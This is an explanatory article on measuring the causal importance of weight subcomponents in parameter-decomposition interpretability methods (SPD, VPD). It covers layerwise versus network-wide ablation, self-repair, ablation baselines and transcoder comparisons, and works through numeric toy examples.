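# Layerwise and global measures of causal importance in neural network interpretability

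## What is causal importance, and in what ways can it be layerwise or global?

Causal importance measures how much a neural network needs one of its parts to process a particular input. It runs from 0, where the network would give the same output without the part, to 1, where the part has to stay whole. The measure comes from parameter decomposition, a family of methods from 2025 and 2026 for splitting a network's weights into small pieces and finding the few that the network needs for each input. Parameter decomposition is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research into how trained networks compute their answers.

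Researchers can look for those few pieces within one layer or across the whole network. This choice comes up in three separate places, and the same method can be layerwise in one and global in another.

### Networks, weights and ablation

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. These vectors, called activations, change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. The weights are stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Most of the network's computation consists of multiplying activation vectors by these matrices to get new activation vectors. A forward pass is one run from the input tokens to the prediction of the next token.

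Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running vector at each position that later layers take as input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer with four layers, 67 million parameters and a 768-dimensional residual stream. In each layer, they decomposed four attention weight matrices (query, key, value and output) and two MLP weight matrices, for a total of 24 across the model.

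To test whether a network needs a part, researchers ablate it (remove it wholly or partly), run the forward pass again and compare the outputs. Deciding what counts as a part is harder. Two obvious candidates are the neuron (a single entry in an MLP's hidden vector) and the attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within attention). In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and that single neurons tend to take part in several unrelated computations.

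A further problem with attention heads is that one computation can spread over several of them. In the four-layer model, several heads in the second layer attend heavily to the previous token. One of them puts most of its attention there, and an analyst would normally label it the "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues deleted small pieces of that layer's query matrix one at a time. Most deletions hardly changed the average attention, but deleting one piece made a large difference to attention on recent tokens, and that piece's weights extend over several heads.

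Parameter decomposition therefore looks for parts without regard to the boundaries of neurons or heads. Braun and colleagues imagine a network with one mechanism that stores the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps using many neurons in several layers. Changing that mechanism's weights would change the output on any input that requires the fact, but setting them to zero should make no difference on other inputs. In its *Paper Summary*, Goodfire, the company where much of this work takes place, says it expects such removable parts to exist because language models contain a vast amount of complexity that is irrelevant to any given prompt.

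Three methods with overlapping authors turn this idea into a procedure. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025) used components that were each as large as the whole network, estimated their importance from gradients and kept a preset number of the highest-scoring ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) switched to much smaller components, a trained function that predicts their importance, and random ablations to check the predictions. adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, dated April 2026 and on arXiv since October 2026) added ablations optimised to do as much damage as possible, and moved the approach from toy networks to the four-layer language model.

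### Splitting a matrix into rank-one subcomponents

SPD introduced small pieces called subcomponents. Each is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of a write vector U and a read vector V, so its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of U times the j-th number of V. A subcomponent takes the dot product of V with the incoming activations, which gives a single number called the inner activation, and adds U scaled by that number to the output.

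Here is a 2-by-2 weight matrix as a sum of two subcomponents:

```
[ 3  1 ]     [ 1  1 ]     [ 2  0 ]
[ 1  1 ]  =  [ 1  1 ]  +  [ 0  0 ]
```

The first subcomponent has U = (1, 1) and V = (1, 1), and the second has U = (2, 0) and V = (1, 0). If the incoming activations are (1, −1), the full matrix outputs (2, 0). The first subcomponent's inner activation is 1 − 1 = 0, so it contributes nothing, and deleting it would not change the output. If the incoming activations are (1, 0), both inner activations equal 1. The first subcomponent then contributes (1, 1) and the second contributes (2, 0), for a total of (3, 1), so deleting either would change the output.

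This split is not the only one. The same matrix is also the sum of its two columns:

```
[ 3  1 ]     [ 3  0 ]     [ 0  1 ]
[ 1  1 ]  =  [ 1  0 ]  +  [ 0  1 ]
```

With this split, the input (1, 0) needs one subcomponent and the input (1, −1) needs two, the reverse of before. The matrix itself doesn't favour either split, so the choice depends on the data. If inputs like (1, −1) are common and inputs like (1, 0) are rare, the first split gives the shorter account of what the network does. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) start from this ambiguity in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They argue that we cannot tell from the weights alone which pieces the model uses, and that its activations are needed as a further constraint.

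A matrix can also have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. In one of the SPD experiments, a toy network compresses five input features into two dimensions, so two rank-one subcomponents would be enough to rebuild its first matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method 20. During training, five of them came to match the matrix's five columns, one per input feature, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Since few features are present at a time, most inputs need fewer subcomponents with this split than they would if the matrix were split into two.

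The subcomponents of a matrix have to sum to the original, or nearly. In VPD, a remainder matrix makes up any difference. Training penalises the remainder's size and treats it as unimportant on every input, so that it can't contain any real computation. Because each subcomponent belongs to only one matrix, a mechanism that spans several layers, like the imagined one for the blue sky, appears as a group of subcomponents. Someone has to assemble the group afterwards by finding subcomponents that tend to matter on the same inputs.

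### Masks, and the definition of causal importance

Here, g denotes the causal importance of one subcomponent on one input. In a language model, g also has to vary by token position. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), which extended SPD to transformers, gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". For a prediction made at "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first, so a subcomponent that responds to "bank" should be able to have a different g at each occurrence.

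The value g works as a floor. During an ablation, researchers multiply the subcomponent by a mask m:

m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1.

If g = 0, the mask equals r, so it can take any value from 0, which deletes the subcomponent, to 1, which leaves it unchanged. If g = 0.5, the mask can take any value from 0.5 to 1. For example, r = 0.4 gives a mask of 0.7. If g = 1, the second term is zero and the mask is 1 for every r, so the subcomponent stays at full strength.

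The sum of the subcomponents, each multiplied by its mask, is a masked weight matrix that replaces the original in the forward pass. The network's output must stay approximately the same for every permitted r, with a separate r for each subcomponent. In the first split above, suppose the input is (1, −1), with g = 0 for the first subcomponent and g = 1 for the second. With r = 0.3, the masked matrix has rows (2.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3), and it still maps (1, −1) to (2, 0), as it would with any other r. But with the same values of g, it maps the input (1, 0) to (2.3, 0.3) instead of (3, 1). If that difference noticeably changes the network's output, the first subcomponent's g is too low for this input.

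The words "for every permitted r" make the requirement strict. A milder rule would ablate all the unimportant subcomponents together, once, and check that the output stays the same. If two subcomponents push the output by equal amounts in opposite directions, deleting both leaves it unchanged, but deleting only one changes it. The milder rule could therefore treat both as unimportant. Under the strict requirement, both count as important, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the VPD paper.

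They want the strict version so that explanations of single inputs can be combined. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the output on one input, and another set does so on a second, then a network containing both sets should still behave correctly on both inputs. That only works if the extra subcomponents don't disrupt the output when present, and a test that removes every unimportant part cannot detect such disruption.

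There are too many possible values of r to test them all. The VPD decomposition starts with 38,912 subcomponents, so even if every mask were exactly 0 or 1, there could be up to 2^38,912 combinations at a single token position. SPD draws each r at random and relies on many training steps to cover the possibilities. VPD does this too, and adds adversarial ablation, a search for the masks that change the output most. The reconstruction loss measures the size of the change. For language models it is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the original and masked models' probability distributions over the next token differ.

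No one measures g directly either, because that would take the same impossible number of forward passes. Instead, a second model, the importance function, predicts g from the activations of the target model (the network under study), and it is trained together with the subcomponents. A reported causal importance is therefore always a prediction, and it can be wrong. Christensen and Smith also caution about the name. In their view an ablation doesn't give a strictly causal result, since other parts of the model can interact with the part removed.

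### The penalty that pushes importance towards 0

Reconstruction loss alone would allow a useless solution in which the importance function returns g = 1 for every subcomponent on every input. This would fix every mask at 1, so the masked network would differ from the original only to the extent that its subcomponents did not sum to the original weights. Researchers would not learn which parts the network needs.

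SPD therefore adds a second term, the importance-minimality loss, which is the sum of |g|^p over all subcomponents of all matrices, where g is a subcomponent's causal importance on a given input. This loss lowers g everywhere, and the reconstruction loss raises it again wherever the lower floor lets an ablation disturb the output. If training goes well, g ends up close to the lowest floor at which ablations don't disturb the output.

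The exponent p affects how heavily the penalty weighs intermediate values of g. With p = 2, two subcomponents at g = 0.5 add 0.25 each to the penalty, half as much in total as one subcomponent at g = 1. With p = 0.4, the pair adds about 1.52, compared with 1 for the single subcomponent, so the penalty favours values near 0 or 1 over many middling ones. Bushnaq and colleagues begin VPD training at p = 2, which is easier to optimise, and lower it steadily to 0.4. They also penalise subcomponents that are important very often, to break up those that serve two unrelated computations.

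The researcher sets the penalty's coefficient, which the VPD team lists among the settings that most often need tuning. If it is too high, the decomposition reconstructs the network badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at the same time. So g depends on how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a shorter description, whereas a weight is a fixed property of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that subcomponents lie on a continuous scale of effect, and they suggest that a future function might predict a cut-off for each level of detail. At the setting they chose, about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents remained in use, and the average token position needed 205 of them.

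### Three choices between layer and network

We can judge a subcomponent's importance by how ablating it changes either its matrix's output or the whole network's output, and the two measures can give different results. In the first split above, the second subcomponent contributes (2, 0) on the input (1, 0), so deleting it changes the matrix's output from (3, 1) to (1, 1). If no later part of the network uses the first coordinate on that input, the final prediction doesn't change, and the subcomponent is important by the first measure but not by the second.

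Cao and colleagues train their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition, to match the output of each matrix, whereas SPD and VPD compare outputs at the end of the network. The VPD team observes that comparing outputs there makes causal importance a poor guide to what happens locally, because a subcomponent may interact strongly with the activations at its layer but have its effect suppressed by later parts of the network. When they want a local measure, they use the inner activation scaled by the length of the write vector.

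Ablation can mask one weight matrix at a time or several at once. Layerwise ablation masks the subcomponents of one matrix and leaves every other matrix intact. Joint ablation masks the subcomponents of many or all matrices in the same forward pass. SPD does both, with a separate loss for each. VPD randomly picks how many matrices to mask at each token position, from 1 to 24, except under adversarial ablation, where it masks them all.

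The term "layerwise" can be misleading. SPD's "layerwise" reconstruction loss ablates one matrix at a time but compares the results at the end of the network, not at the layer's own output. It is therefore layerwise in the number of matrices it ablates and global in where it measures the effect. "Layer" is also ambiguous. In the SPD and VPD papers, a layerwise loss covers one weight matrix, whereas a transformer layer of the VPD model contains six.

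A layerwise importance function takes as input only the activations that enter the matrix whose subcomponents it rates. In SPD, the function uses only part of that information: a single number for each subcomponent, its inner activation. A global importance function, such as the one in VPD, takes activations from all the decomposed matrices together. A layerwise function can still combine information from several token positions, as Christensen and Smith's does, provided that the information comes only from the input to the one matrix.

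| Choice | SPD (2025) | VPD (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where to judge the effect | Output of the network | Output of the network |
| How many matrices to ablate in one forward pass | All in one loss, a single one in the other | A random number from 1 to 24; all 24 under adversarial ablation |
| What the importance function reads | The subcomponent's own inner activation | The inputs of all 24 matrices |

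The two methods agree on the first row and overlap on the second. They take opposite approaches on the third, even though Bushnaq and colleagues had already suggested in the SPD paper that larger models would probably need importance functions that take more information as input, such as the inner activations of all subcomponents.

"Global" can mean two things in this literature. It can mean "across the whole network", as when the VPD team credits one of its members with the first "global causal importance function". It can also mean "over the whole dataset", as when the team writes in the same paper that it hopes to combine "local" explanations of single inputs into "global" ones that hold for everything the model processes. An importance function can be global in the first sense and still give separate values for each input, as VPD's does. From here on, we use "global" to mean across the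 network, and we mention the dataset explicitly when a claim covers all of it.

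## Should importance be judged at the layer or at the network's output?

Suppose a subcomponent in a network's first layer writes a number u, which is 0 or 1 depending on the input. Another part of the network writes c, also 0 or 1, and the next layer computes ReLU(u + c − 1). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network's output is therefore 1 if u and c are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

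Suppose u = 1 on 100 inputs and c = 1 on 10 of them. The subcomponent acts on all 100. Deleting it sets u to 0 and changes the first layer's output on every input, but it changes the network's output only on the 10 inputs with c = 1. On the other 90, the network's output is 0 with or without the subcomponent.

Partial ablation gives the same count. With a mask m on the subcomponent, the next layer computes ReLU(m + c − 1). If c = 0, then m − 1 is never above 0, so the output is 0 for every mask and the causal importance can be 0. If c = 1, the output equals m, so any mask below 1 changes it and the causal importance has to be 1. The subcomponent is important on 10 inputs judged by the network's output, and on 100 judged by the layer's.

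### What each measure captures

It is better to judge importance at the network's output if we want to know what a behaviour depends on. On the 90 inputs with c = 0, the network gives the right answer with or without the subcomponent, so an explanation of those answers can leave it out. If we list the important subcomponents for each of the 100 inputs, this one then appears 10 times instead of 100.

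In real models the saving is larger because of superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. A read vector that matches one feature therefore also picks up a little of many others, and the subcomponent's inner activation is rarely exactly 0. Bushnaq and colleagues expect these small interactions to outnumber the causally important ones, and they call activity that doesn't affect performance "superposition noise". They don't normally train VPD to reproduce the activations inside the network, because a perfect reproduction would include the noise. When they added such a training loss as a test, the error on those activations was 0.33, compared with 0.41 without it, which suggests that training on the output alone already recovers much of what happens inside.

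The case for judging importance at the layer is that the first layer computes u on all 100 inputs, whatever later layers do with it. A full account of that layer therefore includes the 90 inputs on which the subcomponent's causal importance is 0. A measure taken at the layer also stays the same when only later layers change. Suppose more training turns the next layer into ReLU(u + c). Deleting the subcomponent now changes the output on all 100 inputs, from 1 to 0 if c = 0 and from 2 to 1 if c = 1. Its causal importance has risen from 0 to 1 on 90 inputs, but the count at the layer is still 100 because the subcomponent's weights and the activations it reads haven't changed.

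Later layers in language models seem to undo a lot of earlier layers' work. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite, and unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would score very close to 0). GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. When the researchers scaled up one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

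The opposition was also selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the next layer responds to a small increase in each of the directions in which a layer writes most strongly. The next layer mostly either cancelled the increase completely or reinforced it by about half. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which can draw on more context, removes the wrong ones. If so, an importance measure taken at the output will tend to miss the rejected candidates, even though they are part of how the network reaches its answer.

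### Why VPD uses both

Because causal importance can miss local activity that later layers suppress, Bushnaq and colleagues also use the scaled inner activation mentioned earlier. They call it the subcomponent activation:

a = ‖U‖ (V · x)

Here x is the vector of activations entering the weight matrix, and ‖U‖ is the length of the write vector. We include the factor ‖U‖ because doubling U and halving V would halve the inner activation without changing the subcomponent. With this factor, a stays the same. The absolute value of a also equals the distance the matrix's output moves if we delete the subcomponent.

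In the first split of the 2-by-2 matrix in the previous section, both subcomponents have an inner activation of 1 on the input (1, 0). Their write vectors are (1, 1) and (2, 0), so their subcomponent activations are about 1.41 and 2. The sign of a is arbitrary on its own, because flipping the signs of both U and V reverses it without changing the subcomponent. But if one subcomponent is strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, the two groups of inputs may correspond to different roles.

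The team used both measures when it had a language model write short labels for 10,000 subcomponents. For each one, the model was given up to 30 text excerpts with the causal importance and the subcomponent activation marked on the relevant tokens. The team instructed it to give causal importance much more weight and to treat tokens with high activation but low importance as background. The labels therefore mostly describe when the output depends on a subcomponent, which can be less often than the subcomponent activates.

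### Direct, indirect and total effects

The subcomponent activation measures how much a part changes its layer's output, but not which prediction the change favours. To find that out, researchers have to trace the change to the network's output, with or without letting later layers respond to it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these cases using three definitions from causal inference.

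The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every later part of the network responds as it normally would. The direct effect is the change when researchers hold all the other parts at their values from before the ablation. A layer can have a direct effect because it adds its vector to the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, the final scores for each possible next token. The vector can raise or lower these scores even if no later layer reads it. The indirect effect is the change when researchers leave the part itself intact but give the later parts the values they would have after the ablation.

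The direct effect differs from a measure taken at the layer, though the two are easy to confuse. In the example with u and c, the subcomponent reaches the output only through the next layer, so its direct effect is 0 on all 100 inputs, even though it acts on all 100 and has a total effect on 10. McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Causal importance depends on total effects, because SPD and VPD let every later layer respond to the masked weights.

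### Self-repair

One would expect the total effect of removing a useful layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since the removal also deprives later layers of input they may need. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a given athlete plays. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, using 15 alternatives each time. They measured the change in the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

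For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers made up for the loss, a behavior known as self-repair. Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some late MLP layers normally lower the leading token's logit, and they lowered it less after an ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

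In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in ordinary text with smaller ablations, removing single attention heads from several families of models. One was Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens of its training data. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

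Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied so widely from token to token that the average is a poor estimate for any one prediction. On some tokens there was almost no self-repair, and on others the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything else in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the logit as

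(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no later component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough because such ratios easily become extreme.

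*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes self-repair also occurring outside language models, in models that make predictions from tables of data. The researchers compared the prediction read out immediately after a disturbed layer with the model's final prediction. In one model, TabPFN(2.5), disturbing some layers caused a large immediate drop in performance but left the final performance almost unchanged. Performance mostly did not recover after disturbances to early layers.

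### Which measure does self-repair count against?

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component is if it has a large direct effect but the network fully compensates for its ablation. The answer depends on what the compensating part was doing before the ablation.

A part whose removal leaves the output unchanged may have been idle, or another part may have compensated for its loss. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the second case with a toy network in which one part adds x to the output and another adds x only if the first is missing. The total effect of removing the first part is 0, even though that part supplied x in the intact network. Here the total effect is misleading, while the direct effect correctly measures the part's contribution.

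A later component that seems to compensate for the removal of an earlier one may already have been cancelling part of the earlier component's effect. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reads this and adds −0.7x. If we remove the early component, the later one stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3x, which is the pair's net contribution. The direct effect of x therefore overstates the early component's effect on the output.

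There is evidence for both approaches. In GPT-2 models, some attention heads complete a sentence by copying a name from earlier in it, and researchers call certain later heads their "backups". When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the input that the earlier heads normally receive, the backups started copying names too. This fits the idea that the backups can copy names but don't when an earlier head already has.

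In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensation is mostly opposition that was already present before the intervention. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved the activation of these neurons in steps from its normal value towards its value on the partner statement, rather than deleting the neurons, and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict at each step.

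Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of those components changed roughly linearly with the signal. If the components were backups that switch on when the signal is lost, their contributions should instead stay flat for a while and then rise. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 changed reliably with the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction to it. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven changed in the opposite direction to the signal.

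A straight line isn't conclusive, though, because a component that contributes nothing in the intact model and then contributes steadily more as the signal fades would also produce one. Ahmad and colleagues found some inert components among their candidates and some that opposed the verdict from the start. They also selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and they studied only one task besides the name-copying circuit.

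In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of response separately on the name-copying task. They had already identified heads that suppress the name the model is about to predict, so they could measure how much this suppression weakened after an ablation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest name-copying heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression by the identified heads accounted for 0.32 of this, all the other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and the final rescaling for the rest. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it may include weaker opposition from components that Gupta and colleagues did not identify, but real backups could also contribute to it.

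Ablations that removed the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits, had different effects in Pythia models of different sizes. In the model with 410 million parameters, self-repair restored about 0.55 logits, so the output was slightly better than before. In the model with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. Heads that contribute equally can therefore look useless in a small model and important in a large one when judged by the output. The result also suggests that self-repair masks less of a head's contribution in larger models, at least for this task.

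Self-repair makes the total effect a less reliable measure of what a component did, but not of whether the network can manage without it. The distortion is tolerable for many purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers tracing a circuit only have to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely changes how a component is classified, except in borderline cases.

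Causal importance complicates this because the masks can also apply to the compensating part. When two parts can replace each other, the result depends on whether the ablation covers both layers at once. In another toy case from McGrath and colleagues, one part adds x and a later part takes x as input and adds −x, so the output is 0. If we mask only the later part, the output is no longer 0, so the later part needs a causal importance of 1. Once the later part is fixed at full strength, it cancels whatever the first part writes under any mask. The first part can therefore have a causal importance of 0, and the penalty on importance favours this solution. Causal importance alone would then show an important subcomponent removing something that no important subcomponent wrote. The subcomponent activations would show where it came from.

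### What should replace the ablated part?

An ablation has to replace the part it removes with something, and the choice of replacement can change the result by a large factor. The most common replacements are zeros (zero ablation), the part's average value over the dataset (mean ablation), and its value on another, randomly chosen input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average.

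The example with u and c shows how far these can diverge. To the 100 inputs with u = 1, add another 100 with u = 0, and let c = 1 on 40 of those. The value of u then matters on 50 inputs: 10 where the output should be 1 and 40 where it should be 0. If we replace u with the same number everywhere, or with random draws from the 200 inputs, the squared errors in the output add up as follows:

| Ablation | What replaces u | Total squared error |
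|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Resample | 0 or 1, equally often | 25 (on average) |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 8 |

Li and Janson explain such gaps by distinguishing two kinds of damage. The first comes from deleting information about the input, and this is the damage researchers want to measure. The second, which they call spoofing, comes from the replacement value. It can make the input look like a different one to later layers, or combine with the remaining activations into a pattern that never occurred in training. None of the four replacements carries information about the current input, so all four delete the same information. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of the best constant to spoofing.

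Li and Janson measured the excess in GPT-2 Small on the name-copying task. For the median attention head or MLP layer, the effect under optimal ablation was only 11% of the effect under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other three methods came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation also ranked the components differently. As a reference, they replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which disturbs little besides the names. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with this reference, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

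Self-repair also depends on what replaces the ablated component's output. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation of one Pythia-160M head shrank the final normalisation factor on all of the tokens where the head mattered most, while resample ablation did so on 91% of them. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

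Ahmad and colleagues add that zero ablation can do more than remove a signal. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the neutral value is 2, and setting the neuron to 0 takes it twice as far below neutral as the false statement does. If the activations are 5 and 3, the neutral value is 4, and setting the neuron to 0 takes it four times as far below neutral as the false statement does. The same ablation therefore shifts the neuron by a different amount for each pair.

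Li and Janson's optimal ablation does not solve the problem of idle backups. It measures how well the model could have performed without a component, so a component with a perfect backup counts as unimportant by design.

In parameter decomposition, a mask of 0 zero-ablates a subcomponent's contribution. If a subcomponent adds the same vector on every input and the output depends on that vector, SPD and VPD should rate the subcomponent as important, whereas mean or optimal ablation would replace the vector with itself and have no effect. Rating the subcomponent as important suits a method for finding which weights the network needs. But Li and Janson's warning applies to such a method too, since masking can also produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

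### Transcoders and the same choice in training

The choice between layer and output also arises when researchers train transcoders. A transcoder substitutes for an MLP layer. It takes the same input and predicts the MLP's output from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, so that people can study the active ones. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP, and a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the outputs of several. Researchers usually train both kinds to match the activations at each layer, but they can also train them end to end to match the network's final output.

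Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with both kinds of transcoder on their four-layer model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the model's next-token cross-entropy loss increased. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained the usual way did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. The team acknowledges that this comparison favours VPD, because the test measures the final output and only VPD was trained on it.

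They therefore trained new transcoders end to end, using the same measure of output error as VPD, and VPD's advantage disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, and a version with fewer active units raised it by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

But the new transcoders did well only on the kind of input they were trained on. With all four in place, each can receive either the clean input its MLP would get in the original model or the input the earlier transcoders produce, including their errors. Transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given inputs with these errors. Those trained on inputs with errors raised it by as little as 0.32 on such inputs, but by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean ones. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 on both kinds of input, and also when the team replaced one MLP at a time.

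Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with the errors learn to correct for one another's mistakes as well as imitate the MLPs. This resembles self-repair, except that the transcoders compensate rather than the network under study. A close match at the output is therefore weak evidence that each replacement part does what the original did. The team attributes VPD's stability to the many different ablations in its training and to its subcomponents being pieces of the original weights. VPD's own developers made this comparison on one small model, but the transcoders' losses differ so much between conditions that the choice of test clearly matters.

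Transcoders trained one layer at a time performed better. Each raised the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19 on its own, but all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 as their errors accumulated.

Matching activations at each layer also makes the results easier to reproduce. The team trained each method several times from different random starting points and measured how similar each part was to its closest match in another run, with 1 meaning identical. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained to match activations and 0.44 when trained end to end. VPD's read and write vectors scored about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and two good runs could then find different ones.

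## Is it enough to ablate one layer at a time?

Ablating one subcomponent at a time can do little damage, while ablating several together can do much more. The transcoders trained one layer at a time show a similar pattern, but with subcomponents the cause can be redundancy.

Suppose subcomponent A is in one layer and subcomponent B is in a later one. On some input, each adds 1 to a number that the network caps at 1, so either subcomponent alone is enough to produce the output of 1. With masks m_A and m_B, the output is min(1, m_A + m_B).

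When layerwise ablation masks A, B stays at full strength, so the output is min(1, m_A + 1), which equals 1 for every value of m_A. Masking only B gives the same result, so layerwise ablation can assign both subcomponents a causal importance of 0. But if we set both masks to 0 in the same forward pass, the output falls from 1 to 0. An explanation based only on layerwise ablation could therefore leave out both subcomponents that produce the output.

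*Making Sense of Parameter Space Decomposition* introduces decomposition with the example of removing a bicycle's parts one by one, in every situation, and writing down which removals change how the bicycle behaves. If the bicycle has two good brakes, this procedure could suggest that neither matters for stopping.

Under joint ablation, subcomponents A and B can't both have importance 0, but they don't both need importance 1. Their masks can't go below the importance values g_A and g_B, so the output stays at 1 as long as g_A + g_B is at least 1. A can have importance 1 and B importance 0, or the reverse, or both can have 0.5.

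The outcome depends on the exponent p in the importance penalty. When p is below 1, one subcomponent at 1 has a lower penalty than two at 0.5, so training should settle on either A or B, but the losses don't determine which. With p = 2, which SPD used for most of its toy models, two at 0.5 have the lower penalty. In VPD, p falls below 1 during training, so the solution with the lowest penalty changes partway through.

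An importance of 0 for B therefore means only that the network can do without B while A stays in place. Nor does A's importance of 1 mean that the output depends on A, because the output would still be 1 if A alone were deleted. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that in networks with self-repair, a subcomponent may be causally important for an output that doesn't depend on it.

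### Parts that cancel

Other pairs of subcomponents can be removed together, but not separately, without changing the output. Suppose the rest of the network contributes 1 to the output, A adds 1 and B subtracts 1. With masks m_A and m_B, the output is 1 + m_A − m_B. Removing both leaves the output at 1, but removing only A gives 0 and removing only B gives 2.

In an online discussion of VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues say that some other methods look for the largest set of parts they can ablate without changing the output. Such a search would remove the whole cancelling pair. The strict criterion doesn't allow this, because if g_A is below 1, m_A can be below 1 while m_B equals 1, which changes the output. The same holds for B, so both need a causal importance of 1.

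Here is the squared error in the output if an importance function wrongly gives both subcomponents an importance of 0. The random masks are uniform between 0 and 1.

| Ablation | Redundant pair | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Remove both | 1 | 0 |
| Remove one, keep the other intact | 0 | 1 |
| Random masks on both (average) | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Random mask on one, the other intact (average) | 0 | 1/3 |

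Layerwise ablation misses the redundant pair completely. For the cancelling pair, it is the more sensitive of the two random tests because it masks one member of the pair and leaves the other at full strength. When both are masked at random, the two masks are often similar, so their effects partly cancel.

Random joint masks produce an error for both pairs, but the average error can be far below the worst case. For the redundant pair, the average is 1/12 and the worst case is 1. The gap widens quickly with more redundancy. If ten subcomponents could each produce the output alone, random masks would sum to less than 1 in only about one draw in 3.6 million, but removing all ten would still reduce the output to 0. VPD also uses masks chosen by an adversary because of gaps like this.

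Bushnaq and colleagues defend the strict criterion with an extreme example in the VPD paper. The example is a decomposition with one invented component for every training input. Each component produces the correct output for its own input, and has importance 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One more component, which is never important, makes the components sum to the original weights. If we remove all the unimportant components at once, the output is correct on every training input. But this decomposition is only a lookup table, which we could build without looking inside the network. It fails the strict criterion because the components for other inputs would disturb the output if we left some of them in.

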